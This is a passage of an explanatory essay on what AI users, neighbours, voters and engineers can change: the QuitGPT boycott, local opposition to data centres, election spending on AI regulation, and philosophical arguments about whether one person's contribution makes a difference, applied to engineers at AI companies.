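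The letter worked because a single company, Anthropic, could disable both models for all users and complied. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled the copies. Chip controls need the cooperation of manufacturers, shippers, cloud companies and allied governments, and any of them can weaken the controls.

Of the government choices in this section, international declarations depend most on later choices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, and no one had the power to penalise them. California has legally required the largest developers to publish their frameworks since January 2026. Even there, someone in the attorney general's office has to read what a company publishes, compare it with what the company does, and decide whether to sue.

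## What can citizens change as users, neighbours and voters?

Most people will never work for an AI company or a regulator, but they can cancel a chatbot subscription, object to a data centre near their home, and vote. Other people can offset each of these choices. The money from a cancelled subscription may go to a rival company, a developer may build a rejected data centre in the next town, and a rich donor can pay to persuade other voters.

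### Users and the campaign to quit ChatGPT

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Many of its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Others objected that the US immigration agency ICE screened job applicants with a system built on an OpenAI model. More than 17,000 people signed pledges early on, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

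The campaign grew much faster after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, which had just fallen out with Anthropic. Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that by early March the organisers claimed 1.5 million people had taken action. They later claimed 2.5 million, then 4 million, then 4.5 million.

Most of the people counted in the ChatGPT boycott may not have cancelled anything. The count of 2.5 million included people who had only promised to leave or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The organisers reached their later figure of 4 million by combining signatures, social media shares and data on app use, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Someone who signed, shared and cancelled could be counted three times.

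In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview, the organisers gave a much lower estimate of 200,000 cancelled subscriptions, which nobody has independently verified. At $20 a month each, that would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or about 0.2% of the more than $20 billion a year it was earning. The organisers also said they had cut the company's market value by $1.5 billion, which is $7,500 per cancellation, or 31 years of one subscriber's fees. OpenAI had no public share price that could have shown such a fall.

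They also said that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by almost 600% right after the Pentagon deal. Even a rise that large can remove few users. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes the app each day, a 600% increase raises that to seven. Over five days, the app would lose an extra 30 users in 10,000, or 0.3%.

Independent data show that the market changed, but not why. In June 2026 ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell below half for the first time, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in Ubergizmo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (2026). *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users and that people were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. A company can lose market share while it gains users. If ChatGPT grew from 900 million users to 1,000 million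 while its rivals grew from 800 million to 1,050 million, its share would fall from 53% to 49% without anyone leaving. A boycott by 200,000 people would be too small to notice in such figures.

Lost sales may be the wrong measure of a boycott's strength, however. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). He found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of press coverage, especially if their reputation was already declining. A boycott that few customers join can therefore succeed if many people read about it.

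QuitGPT did attract coverage. Its organisers say that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he had handled the Pentagon deal badly, though admitting that is much less than cancelling it. Brockman's decision not to make his second political donation was closer to what the organisers wanted, but his employees were also pressing him.

Customers who switched to another chatbot could reward a company whose conduct they preferred, although they did not reduce the use of AI. Those who stayed also had some influence through their ratings, which help train the model.

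The organisers have since turned to elections. In QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, they and more than 50 other groups ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, the political fund that Brockman supported. Senator Ed Markey and several members of the House have signed. It is easier to check whether politicians comply than whether people keep a promise to delete an app, since American campaign funds have to report their spending.

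### Neighbours and data centres

A company can offer a chatbot in a town without asking anyone there, but it usually needs local permission to build a data centre. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes a proposed data centre in Monroe County, Georgia, worth roughly $6 billion. In August 2025 several hundred people came to a meeting about the project, having organised through a Facebook group, yard signs and meetings at a restaurant. The county commissioners rejected it 5–0.

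Three organisations count such cases across the United States. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, a market research service, also surveys public officials, but counts only cancellations. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects stopped by community opposition. All three do business with companies that worry about such opposition, so they have some reason to present it as serious.

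| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts of power demand |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not stated | At least $260 billion |
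| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | Not stated |

Data Center Watch's figures for 2025 come from Fortune (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from its own *Q1 2026*, and those for the second quarter from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's count for 2025 comes from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and its later count from its own *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Relae's count, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025, comes from Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026).

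The trend is clear, but the dollar totals are very uncertain. Heatmap counted about $130 billion in cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, while *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for the same months. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, and the people tracking cancellations have to judge whether neighbours, a lack of electricity or a change of business plan ended each project. Delays and cancellations also mean different things, so adding the rows together would be misleading.

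### Stopped, or only moved?

Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal at a nearby site as a new project, so the old one still counts as blocked. In its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covered the period up to March 2025, only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. Of that, $14 billion was a single Arizona project by the developer Tract, which withdrew it in spring 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area that August. Another developer, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million project in Virginia and returned to the site with a building about a third of the size. Without these two projects, the blocked total falls to about $3.3 billion.

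Other developers have adapted in similar ways. Louisville Public Media (2025) reported in June 2025 that the company behind a $6 billion data centre in Kentucky would try instead to build on the site of a drive-in cinema. In Utah, the developer of a complex nearly three times the size of Manhattan halved its plans after protests about water, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). Google withdrew a proposal in Indiana minutes before the deciding vote, which allowed it to apply again after three months instead of the year required after a rejection. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

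A count of blocked projects can mislead. Suppose a company needs one $10 billion data centre and proposes it in three towns. Two refuse and the third agrees. A tracker may record $20 billion of blocked projects, although the company has built the one data centre it needed.

Whether refusing a data centre reduces total computing power depends on what is in shortest supply. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. If transformers are scarcest, a cancelled project frees some for another site, and the country may end up with just as many working data centres. If sites with permission are scarcest, each refusal has a larger effect on total computing power.

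Sites for data centres were still fairly easy to find in 2025. Of about 770 planned projects that Heatmap tracked, 99 faced opposition and 25, or about 3%, were cancelled. In 2026 opposition became much harder to avoid. Data Center Watch had identified 142 opposition groups in March 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that the number rose from 396 at the end of that year to 833 three months later. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

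Some towns now ban data centres because companies have approached neighbouring towns. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, banned them for a year after Google proposed one in the next town. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month ban without receiving a proposal. New York has paused the largest new data centres across the state, and a statewide ban in Maine fell one vote short in the House. A statewide ban is harder to avoid than a town's because a company has to leave the state to build.

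Neighbours can also succeed without affecting AI. Most of them object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, and a smaller building or a different site may solve their problem. But the new site may be in a community less able to resist. Gutierrez examined 46 projects that opponents had stopped or stalled, and compared the people living within three miles of each with the rest of the country. Only two projects were in the fifth of places with the highest share of low-income residents, where an even spread would put about nine. This could mean that poorer communities lose more often, or that developers propose fewer projects there. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't include projects that went ahead.

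### What is one vote worth?

Local opponents of data centres often win by changing who holds office. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member on the ballot who had supported an Amazon data centre. No single voter decided that result, and one vote is far less likely to decide a national election, though it may still be worth casting.

*What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), by Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. Presidents win electoral votes state by state, so one person's vote decides the result only if their state is tied and the winner needs that state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin calculated both probabilities from forecasts made a week before the election and multiplied them. The chance was 1 in 60 million for the average voter, and about 1 in 10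 million in a few closely contested states, such as New Mexico and Virginia.

Suppose the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off. The total benefit is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth

$30,000,000,000 ÷ 60,000,000 = $500.

In New Mexico the same vote is worth $3,000. Almost all of the money goes to other people, so this argument gives no reason to vote to someone who cares only about their own $100.

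The answer depends heavily on the $100 figure and on whether the voter can tell which candidate is better. A voter with a 60% chance of being right has a 40% chance of helping to elect the worse candidate, so the expected benefit falls to (0.6 − 0.4) × $500, or $100. If AI policy accounts for a twentieth of the difference between the candidates, $5 of that $100 comes from AI policy, which is still a reasonable return on a few minutes of reading about the candidates' views on AI.

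A local vote affects fewer people but is much more likely to be decisive. Suppose 4,000 people vote for mayor in a town of 10,000. If a forecast has the two candidates level, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the chance of an exact tie among the other voters is about 1 in 500. If the better mayor is worth $100 to each resident, the vote is worth $1,000,000 ÷ 500 = $2,000. But if the winner merely sends a noisy data centre to the next town, that town's losses must be subtracted from the total benefit.

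### The money against Alex Bores

A donor can influence thousands of votes at once. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress (WYSU, 2026). Bores recalls in *Alex Bores* (2026) that Leading the Future soon named him its main target and later promised to spend at least $10 million against him.

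Supporters of AI regulation also spent heavily. By late June, AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, according to Fortune (2026). About $22 million came from groups that want lighter regulation and nearly $28 million from groups that want more safety rules. Nearly half of all the spending went to this one race, according to a news report quoted on skybrian-links, which is almost $250 per voter if 100,000 people voted.

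Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the spending did not replace a supporter of AI regulation with an opponent. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the race did not simply show money getting results. Leading the Future's attacks also made Bores nationally known, which may have won him some votes.

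The fund may have wanted to frighten other candidates more than to change who represented Manhattan. Bores wrote that the race "will tell every other politician whether AI can be checked at all". Counts of elections won and lost leave out any legislator who quietly drops a bill to avoid such a campaign. Fortune found that AI companies had got little for their money across 35 elections, but it looked only at results, and did so before most of the money had been spent. *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC analysis republished by Rep. Lieu's office, reported that the two largest AI funds had spent $44 million by the end of June, out of more than $200 million raised.

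Money can give a donor more influence over an election than an ordinary citizen has, but matching spending by the other side can remove that advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that $10 million of advertising changes the minds of 2% of 100,000 voters. The donor has moved 2,000 votes at $5,000 each, while an ordinary citizen has one. If the other side spends as much to equal effect, the campaigns cancel out, and the citizen still has one vote. Opponents with less money can't count on cancelling out the donor's campaign, and legislators targeted by a fund this large may have no wealthy allies.

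### What the midterms changed

Democrats won the midterm elections in November. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried the result would slow data centre construction. The election had not changed any federal AI law by early December, because the new Congress does not meet until January, and President Trump can still veto what that Congress passes. The clearest effect will probably be on bills that rely on Republican votes alone. The 2025 budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws passed the House by a single vote, and a similar bill would probably fail in the new Congress.

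Voters also did not give the winners clear instructions on AI. Before the midterms, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections, though candidates in both parties campaigned on the subject.

In a 2026 Gallup poll cited by The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, about 70% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home. Federal policy conflicts with that view, since Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed up permits for large data centres. But people who oppose a data centre nearby don't necessarily want fewer nationwide. Data Center Watch's first report cites an earlier survey in which most people supported building data centres in general but were sceptical about having one in their own community.

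Elections can also leave such a gap open for years, because voters choose candidates on many issues at once. Suppose 70 voters in 100 oppose data centres and 30 support them. If only four of the opponents and three of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a candidate gains one vote by siding with the majority, and a donation from a developer could easily be worth more than that.

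A ballot measure removes this problem by letting citizens vote on one issue alone, much as an annual pass would have let Ithaca's residents decide whether they wanted to keep their railway. Seventeen measures on data centres advanced in the 2026 elections, covering matters such as zoning, noise, water and whether voters must approve new projects. But most questions about how companies train and test AI models never reach a local ballot.

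### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Consumers acted before governments did on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used as propellants in most spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon passed the first state ban. The federal government banned them from nearly all spray cans in 1978. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreed to phase them out.

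Shoppers probably made the American ban easier, though the order of events doesn't prove that they caused the treaty. By 1978 manufacturers had less business to defend, and pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and other propellants had shown that people could manage without CFCs. Scientists' warnings influenced officials as well as shoppers, so the government might have acted even if sales hadn't fallen.

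Shoppers alone could not have solved the problem. They could easily switch deodorants, but factories also used CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners, foam and solvents, and hardly anyone could buy a CFC-free refrigerator. These other uses kept growing, and by 1987 world production of the two main CFCs was almost back to its 1974 level.

The treaty had more direct causes. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which alarmed the public even though researchers had not yet established its cause. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits. American companies had already lost most of the aerosol market and had reason to want foreign competitors restricted too. The earlier boycott may have helped indirectly by making the American ban easier, which gave American companies that reason.

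As a rough comparison, European consumers mostly went on buying CFC sprays and their governments resisted strict limits for longer, but those governments signed the treaty too. A country could therefore join without a large fall in purchases, though the fall in American purchases may explain why the United States pushed for an agreement earlier. Consumers probably caused much of the early fall in aerosol use, made the American ban easier to introduce, and contributed less, and only indirectly, to the treaty.

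People who leave ChatGPT are in one respect in a weaker position than those shoppers, who could avoid CFCs by buying a roll-on deodorant, because they usually switch to another AI model. They can favour a company with better rules, but if they object to something every company does, they need a law that applies to all AI companies.

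## What is an individual engineer responsible for?

An engineer at OpenAI helps build what the company releases, and so is much closer to any harm the product does than a customer who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT. Yet both can make the same excuse, that their own choice makes no difference.

An engineer who says "what I do makes no difference" might mean that one shortcut is too small for anybody to notice, that a launch will go ahead whoever objects, or that a colleague will write the code instead. Each version of this excuse needs its own answer, and sometimes the excuse is true.

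Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes, summarises a 1975 article by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Glover accepted that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference, but he thought people often misjudge when that is so. One mistake, which he called a size illusion, is to go from correctly thinking that a donation won't end a famine to thinking that it won't help anyone. Similarly, an engineer who fixes one fault doesn't make AI safe, but may spare a thousand people a wrong medical answer.

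### A bean from every plate

In Glover's best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat a lunch of 100 baked beans each. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but all the beans are gone. Glover held that each bandit has still done as much harm as if he had taken one villager's whole lunch. Under his *principle of divisibility*, a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of the harm that people do notice, not as zero.

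Software can spread a small harm over millions of people. If a careless change delays each of 100 million users by one second, hardly anyone will complain, but together they lose about 28,000 hours, or more than three years.

Derek Parfit gave a harsher example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the electric current reaching all of a thousand victims. By the end every victim is in severe pain, though no single press made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. It is hard to say which torturer hurt whom, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them did wrong. If the effects of each press can't explain the wrong, Parfit wrote, "we must appeal to what the torturers together do" (quoted in the New Statesman). An act that harms nobody by itself can then be wrong because it belongs to "a set of acts together causing perceptible harm"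 (Shrader-Frechette, *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, 1987).

Parfit later gave up this principle, writing "The mistake was mine" in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft. He argued there that the effects of single acts are enough after all. He imagined a torturer's innocent nephew who tries the machine while the torturers are on holiday. The machine is already half primed, and it makes no difference to the victims whether other people or a flash of lightning primed it. The effect that matters is the amount the nephew's own press adds, spread over a thousand people. Parfit also thought it was often hard to say who belongs to the group that acts together.

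His later view is easier to apply at work, because an engineer who skips a safety check adds the same risk whether the model's other weaknesses come from colleagues' shortcuts or from accidents in the training data. But the view assumes that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

Dividing a total equally among the contributors has limits too. It works for the beans because each bean matters, whatever the other bandits take. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) gives the example of five people who together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each person with five lives, so the fifth could justify staying with the group instead of saving someone nobody else could reach.

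### One purchase in twenty-five

Kagan defends the idea that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, so he needs to show that acts like these do have consequences. His main example is a shopper who buys a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher doesn't respond to every sale, but orders another crate of 25 whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases therefore change nothing, while one in 25 leads a farm to raise 25 more chickens. For a shopper who doesn't know the count, the expected effect is

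1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken,

the same as if the butcher had ordered a replacement for every bird.

Kagan then corrects this simple version. If 67 people buy a chicken today, the butcher reorders two crates, and would have done so if any one of them had stayed at home. Even the 50th buyer made no difference, because the next customer would have been the 50th instead. If exactly 75 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the third crate by staying at home. A purchase therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and the chance of that is still one in 25. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knew that exactly 66 others were buying would do the chickens no harm by buying one.

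He thinks the torturers are in the same position as the shoppers. If a victim says "no" when first asked about pain and "yes" at the end, the answer must change at some point, so at least one press must make a perceptible difference. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replies that there may be no exact point, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. An engineer doesn't have to settle this dispute. Most decisions about AI products have clearer thresholds, because somebody eventually decides whether to launch.

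The weak point in Kagan's argument is the chance of one in 25. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 next time only if he sold more than 18,000. One buyer could trigger 5,000 extra shirts, so by Kagan's reasoning the chance should be about one in 5,000 and the expected effect one shirt. But given his sales record, Richard will almost certainly not sell exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

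Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar slack. Supermarkets throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and ranchers often raise as many cattle as their land allows, whatever the price. One shopper's decision is then almost sure to have no effect on how many cattle ranchers raise.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree about Richard but disagree about chickens. They cite an estimate which implies that if Americans bought a million more chickens in a week, farms would raise about 760,000 more. That increase is the combined effect of a million single purchases, so their individual effects can't all be near zero. If slack absorbed nine out of ten purchases, it would also absorb nine tenths of a large rise in demand, and the evidence suggests that it doesn't. And no shopper knows national sales precisely enough to be sure that they are far from a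 threshold. Isaacs and colleagues calculate, on fairly cautious assumptions, that one purchase leads to at least 0.68 extra chickens on average.

Their argument about chickens is stronger, because a shopper who doesn't know what millions of other people are doing has an expected effect close to the average. Engineers are often more like Richard's customers. An office is small enough for them to know roughly what their colleagues will do, and that knowledge can make their chance of deciding an outcome much smaller or much larger than the average.

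### Twenty objections out of 400

Suppose a company with 400 staff delays a launch if at least 20 object. An engineer's objection changes the outcome only if exactly 19 of the other 399 object. If every number of other objectors from 0 to 399 is equally likely, the chance of that is one in 400. If a delay would prevent 40,000 units of harm, the objection prevents 100 units on average.

But the engineer probably knows more than that. The number of colleagues who object will be near 0 if objecting is almost unheard of at the company, and may be near 100 if the model has just caused a scandal. An engineer who is sure it will be one or the other has almost no chance of deciding the result. The table shows how quickly the chance changes if each colleague decides independently.

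| What the engineer believes about each colleague | Expected number of other objectors | Chance that exactly 19 object |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of objecting | 4 | 1 in 33 million |
| 5% chance | 20 | 1 in 11 |
| 10% chance | 40 | 1 in 17,500 |
| 25% chance | 100 | Practically zero |

Real offices are less extreme, because colleagues who see the same alarming test result tend to object together, which makes very small and very large numbers of objectors more likely. Still, the pattern resembles presidential elections, where a vote in a closely contested state is worth several times the average.

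Before deciding that an objection is pointless, the engineer should find out how the company decides whether to launch. There may be no set number of objections that would stop a launch. One executive may decide alone, or one safety reviewer may have the power to stop it. In that case, a clear demonstration that a safeguard fails could matter more than 19 signatures, since it gives that person a reason to wait.

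The engineer should also ask colleagues what they think and whether they would object if somebody else went first, since Granovetter's threshold model suggests that some people will act only after others have. If 12 others are ready to object, the engineer's own objection makes 13, which isn't enough to delay the launch. But if an afternoon of conversations has a 30% chance of persuading seven more, for a total of 20, it has a 30% chance of delaying the launch. If the engineer learns that 100 colleagues have already objected, they could spend the time on a problem that nobody else has noticed.

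A delay is useful only if the harm is real and the company uses the time to prevent it. Often the engineer can't tell in advance. In another example from Parfit's draft, floodwater threatens ten miners, who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B, and closing a second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine in either case. People on the surface ought to close the third gate, even though they know one of the others would save all ten, because choosing between those two would save only five on average. An engineer who isn't sure whether a fault is serious may be in a similar position. A week of extra tests wastes time if the fault is trivial and may be too short if it is grave, but it can still be the right thing to ask for.

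### Helping without deciding the outcome

Some people think this arithmetic misses the point. Many people vote because they think it helps a little to elect their candidate, though they don't expect one vote to decide the result. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that they are right, because an act can help bring about an outcome without making the difference.

Nefsky uses another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart bound for 10,000 men suffering from thirst. One pint gives each man one extra drop, too little to feel, but all the pints together would relieve everyone. Nefsky thinks adding a pint helps as long as the men might still get relief and might still fail to get it partly because too few people contributed.

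Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* illustrates the condition with a parking meter. A driver who knows that parking is free after six o'clock adds coins for the evening anyway. The police see time on the meter and leave the car alone, so the coins played a part in what happened. But they didn't help, because the driver couldn't have got a ticket for not paying.

Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky's condition picks out the right cases. He replaces the other 9,999 people with a machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a pint now seems pointless, yet the men may still go thirsty for lack of water, so the condition is still met. If Nefsky answered that only a lack of human acts counts, then adding a pint would also be useless beside 9,999 separate machines that each might release one pint, even though it would have the same effect as it does beside 9,999 people. This is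 a serious objection, because whether a pint helps shouldn't depend on who or what pours the others.

Even if Nefsky is right that an engineer has a reason to object, her view doesn't show how strong that reason is. The reason would apply if 20 objections could stop a launch and only about four were likely, but not if 100 colleagues were certain to object. She thinks the resulting duty is what Immanuel Kant called imperfect, meaning people must act on it often enough but not at every opportunity. An engineer who has challenged several risky launches may let one pass, but one who has found a reason to keep quiet every time has failed in the duty, even if each reason sounded good.

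### If I refuse, somebody else will

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who is offered a job in chemical weapons research. George believes that nobody should develop such weapons, but he knows that another chemist will accept if he refuses. Unlike the effect of one bean, the effect of the work is large, but it will happen whether or not George takes the job. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this *pre-emption* and points out that Kagan's reasoning doesn't help here, because if somebody is certain to take the job, George's refusal has no chance of stopping the research. In Williams's version, refusing might even make things worse, because the other chemist would pursue the work more enthusiastically.

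William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, argued in a 2014 article on career choice that someone who takes a morally doubtful but well-paid job may do more good than harm if the employer would have filled it anyway and they give much of the salary to good charities. For example, if an engineer in such a job donates $100,000 a year and the next candidate would have given $5,000, charities gain $95,000 a year, while the company gets much the same work from either person.

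"Much the same" is a weak assumption at an AI company, which may have chosen this engineer because the next candidate was worse. The excuse gets weaker the better the engineer is at the job. Suppose the next candidate's work on a dangerous project would do $2 million of expected harm a year, and the engineer who takes the job works 10% faster. The extra harm is $200,000 a year, more than twice what the charities gain.

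Replaceability also reduces the credit for good work, and engineers who cite it to excuse harmful work can't consistently reject this. A researcher who takes a safety post that an equally good candidate wanted has added little, not counting what the other candidate does instead. People who join a frontier company to make it safer should therefore ask what they would do there that the next applicant wouldn't.

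Glover also warned that if people came to believe that harmful acts are fine whenever they make no difference, many would persuade themselves that their own acts made none. An engineer offered a large salary has a reason to overestimate how easily the company could find somebody else.

Williams objected on other grounds. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. A moral theory that requires him to make them, because a keener chemist would otherwise take the job, treats his convictions as one more item in a sum. Williams thought this attacked George's *integrity*. The objection explains why refusing can be reasonable even when it changes nothing outside George's own life. It is less convincing if George could have slowed the research and saved lives, since other people would then have died so that he could keep a clear conscience.

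Others appeal to *complicity*. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intend to do their part in a joint project share authorship of what the group does. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies that this can't explain why anyone should add water to the cart. If the pint is useless, it is unclear why pouring it counts as doing one's part. If showing solidarity is enough, holding up a banner would do as well. Her reply is weaker when applied to an engineer who builds a harmful system, because the engineer's part is clear. The engineer's code is in the product, even though somebody else could have written it.

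Parfit's draft suggests why people can be to blame for something that would have happened without them. Two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither man shortened the victim's life, but if neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each also made it more likely that the other would. Likewise, engineers who excuse their work by telling one another that everybody in the industry does it may be helping to make that true.

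### When hundreds of people contributed

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible if something goes wrong. The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about this *problem of many hands* in 1980. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and named three other obstacles to accountability: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own their software while disclaiming liability for it. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues extended her analysis to machine learning in 2022.

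If each of 50 teams accepts a 1% chance of a serious fault in its own part of a system, and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one serious fault is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Nobody decided to accept that larger risk. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility can be spread so thinly over teams and levels of management that nobody is answerable for the result.

The problem is worse when the teams work for different companies, where one may supply the data, another the model and a third the product. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers about this and found that they took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. Sometimes each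 company is right that its own component isn't at fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can come from the way components interact, and that commercial secrecy may keep any one company from seeing it.

Organisations can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who answers for what. *What's my role?* (2024) describes Thompson's proposal to create separate oversight bodies and give conflicting duties to different people. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date, for instance, shouldn't also decide whether the tests were good enough. Cooper likewise wants companies to assign responsibility while they are building a system, instead of looking for a culprit after it fails.

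In a 2006 article, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young examined responsibility in the clothing industry. Factory owners underpay their workers because exporters press them for low prices, and exporters do so because multinational companies press them too. As Venkatesh explains, each business believes that a harsher competitor would replace it if it treated people better. Blaming any one of them for the whole system seems unfair and may change nothing.

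Young therefore separated blame for past harm from *forward-looking responsibility*. Everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares this responsibility, and they meet it mainly by joining with others to change the system. How much each person should do depends on their power to change things, how much they benefit, their interest in change, and whether they belong to a group that can act together. A well-paid engineer at a frontier company ranks high on at least power and benefit, even if no past accident was their fault. Young's approach suits a race between companies, where a firm that slows down alone may lose to the others. But it is vague about how much is enough, and an engineer could join a working group on standards and feel excused for taking shortcuts in their own work.

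### What software workers worry about

Engineers can take responsibility only for problems they notice and can influence. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21 across five continents, including people at non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. The study let people name their own concerns, which included military uses and privacy, whereas earlier research had often asked how developers apply a principle such as fairness.

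The engineers' main difficulty was a lack of power. Insecure jobs and their employers' incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need collective power to fix ethical problems as well as training to spot them. People with strong concerns were probably more likely to answer such a survey, so *It's about power* is better evidence of the obstacles engineers face than of how common their concerns are.

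A larger survey suggests that the worries are common. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research from Oslo in which more than half of 421 developers, surveyed in 2024, said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Regret can't change a finished project, but it may affect how a developer responds to the next one.

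Speaking up can put an engineer's job at risk. Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models, and Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams, as *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts. Microsoft said it had moved people into its product teams. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 may have made engineers even more cautious.

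Widder (2022), in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, advised engineers whose concerns went unanswered to find other work, because they were in such demand that they would lose little or no pay. That advice depends on the job market and on the person. It was always less useful to engineers whose right to stay in a country depended on their employer, and AI now writes much of the code that junior programmers used to be paid to write.

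Engineers who act together share the burden. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) collects 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and describes employees as a possible counterweight to companies' drive for growth and profit. The collection shows that such action is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because failures that attract little attention are less likely to be documented.

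### Objecting, refusing, leaving or staying

An engineer with a serious concern can raise it, refuse the task, leave the company, or stay and do the work. The theories don't all favour the same choice.

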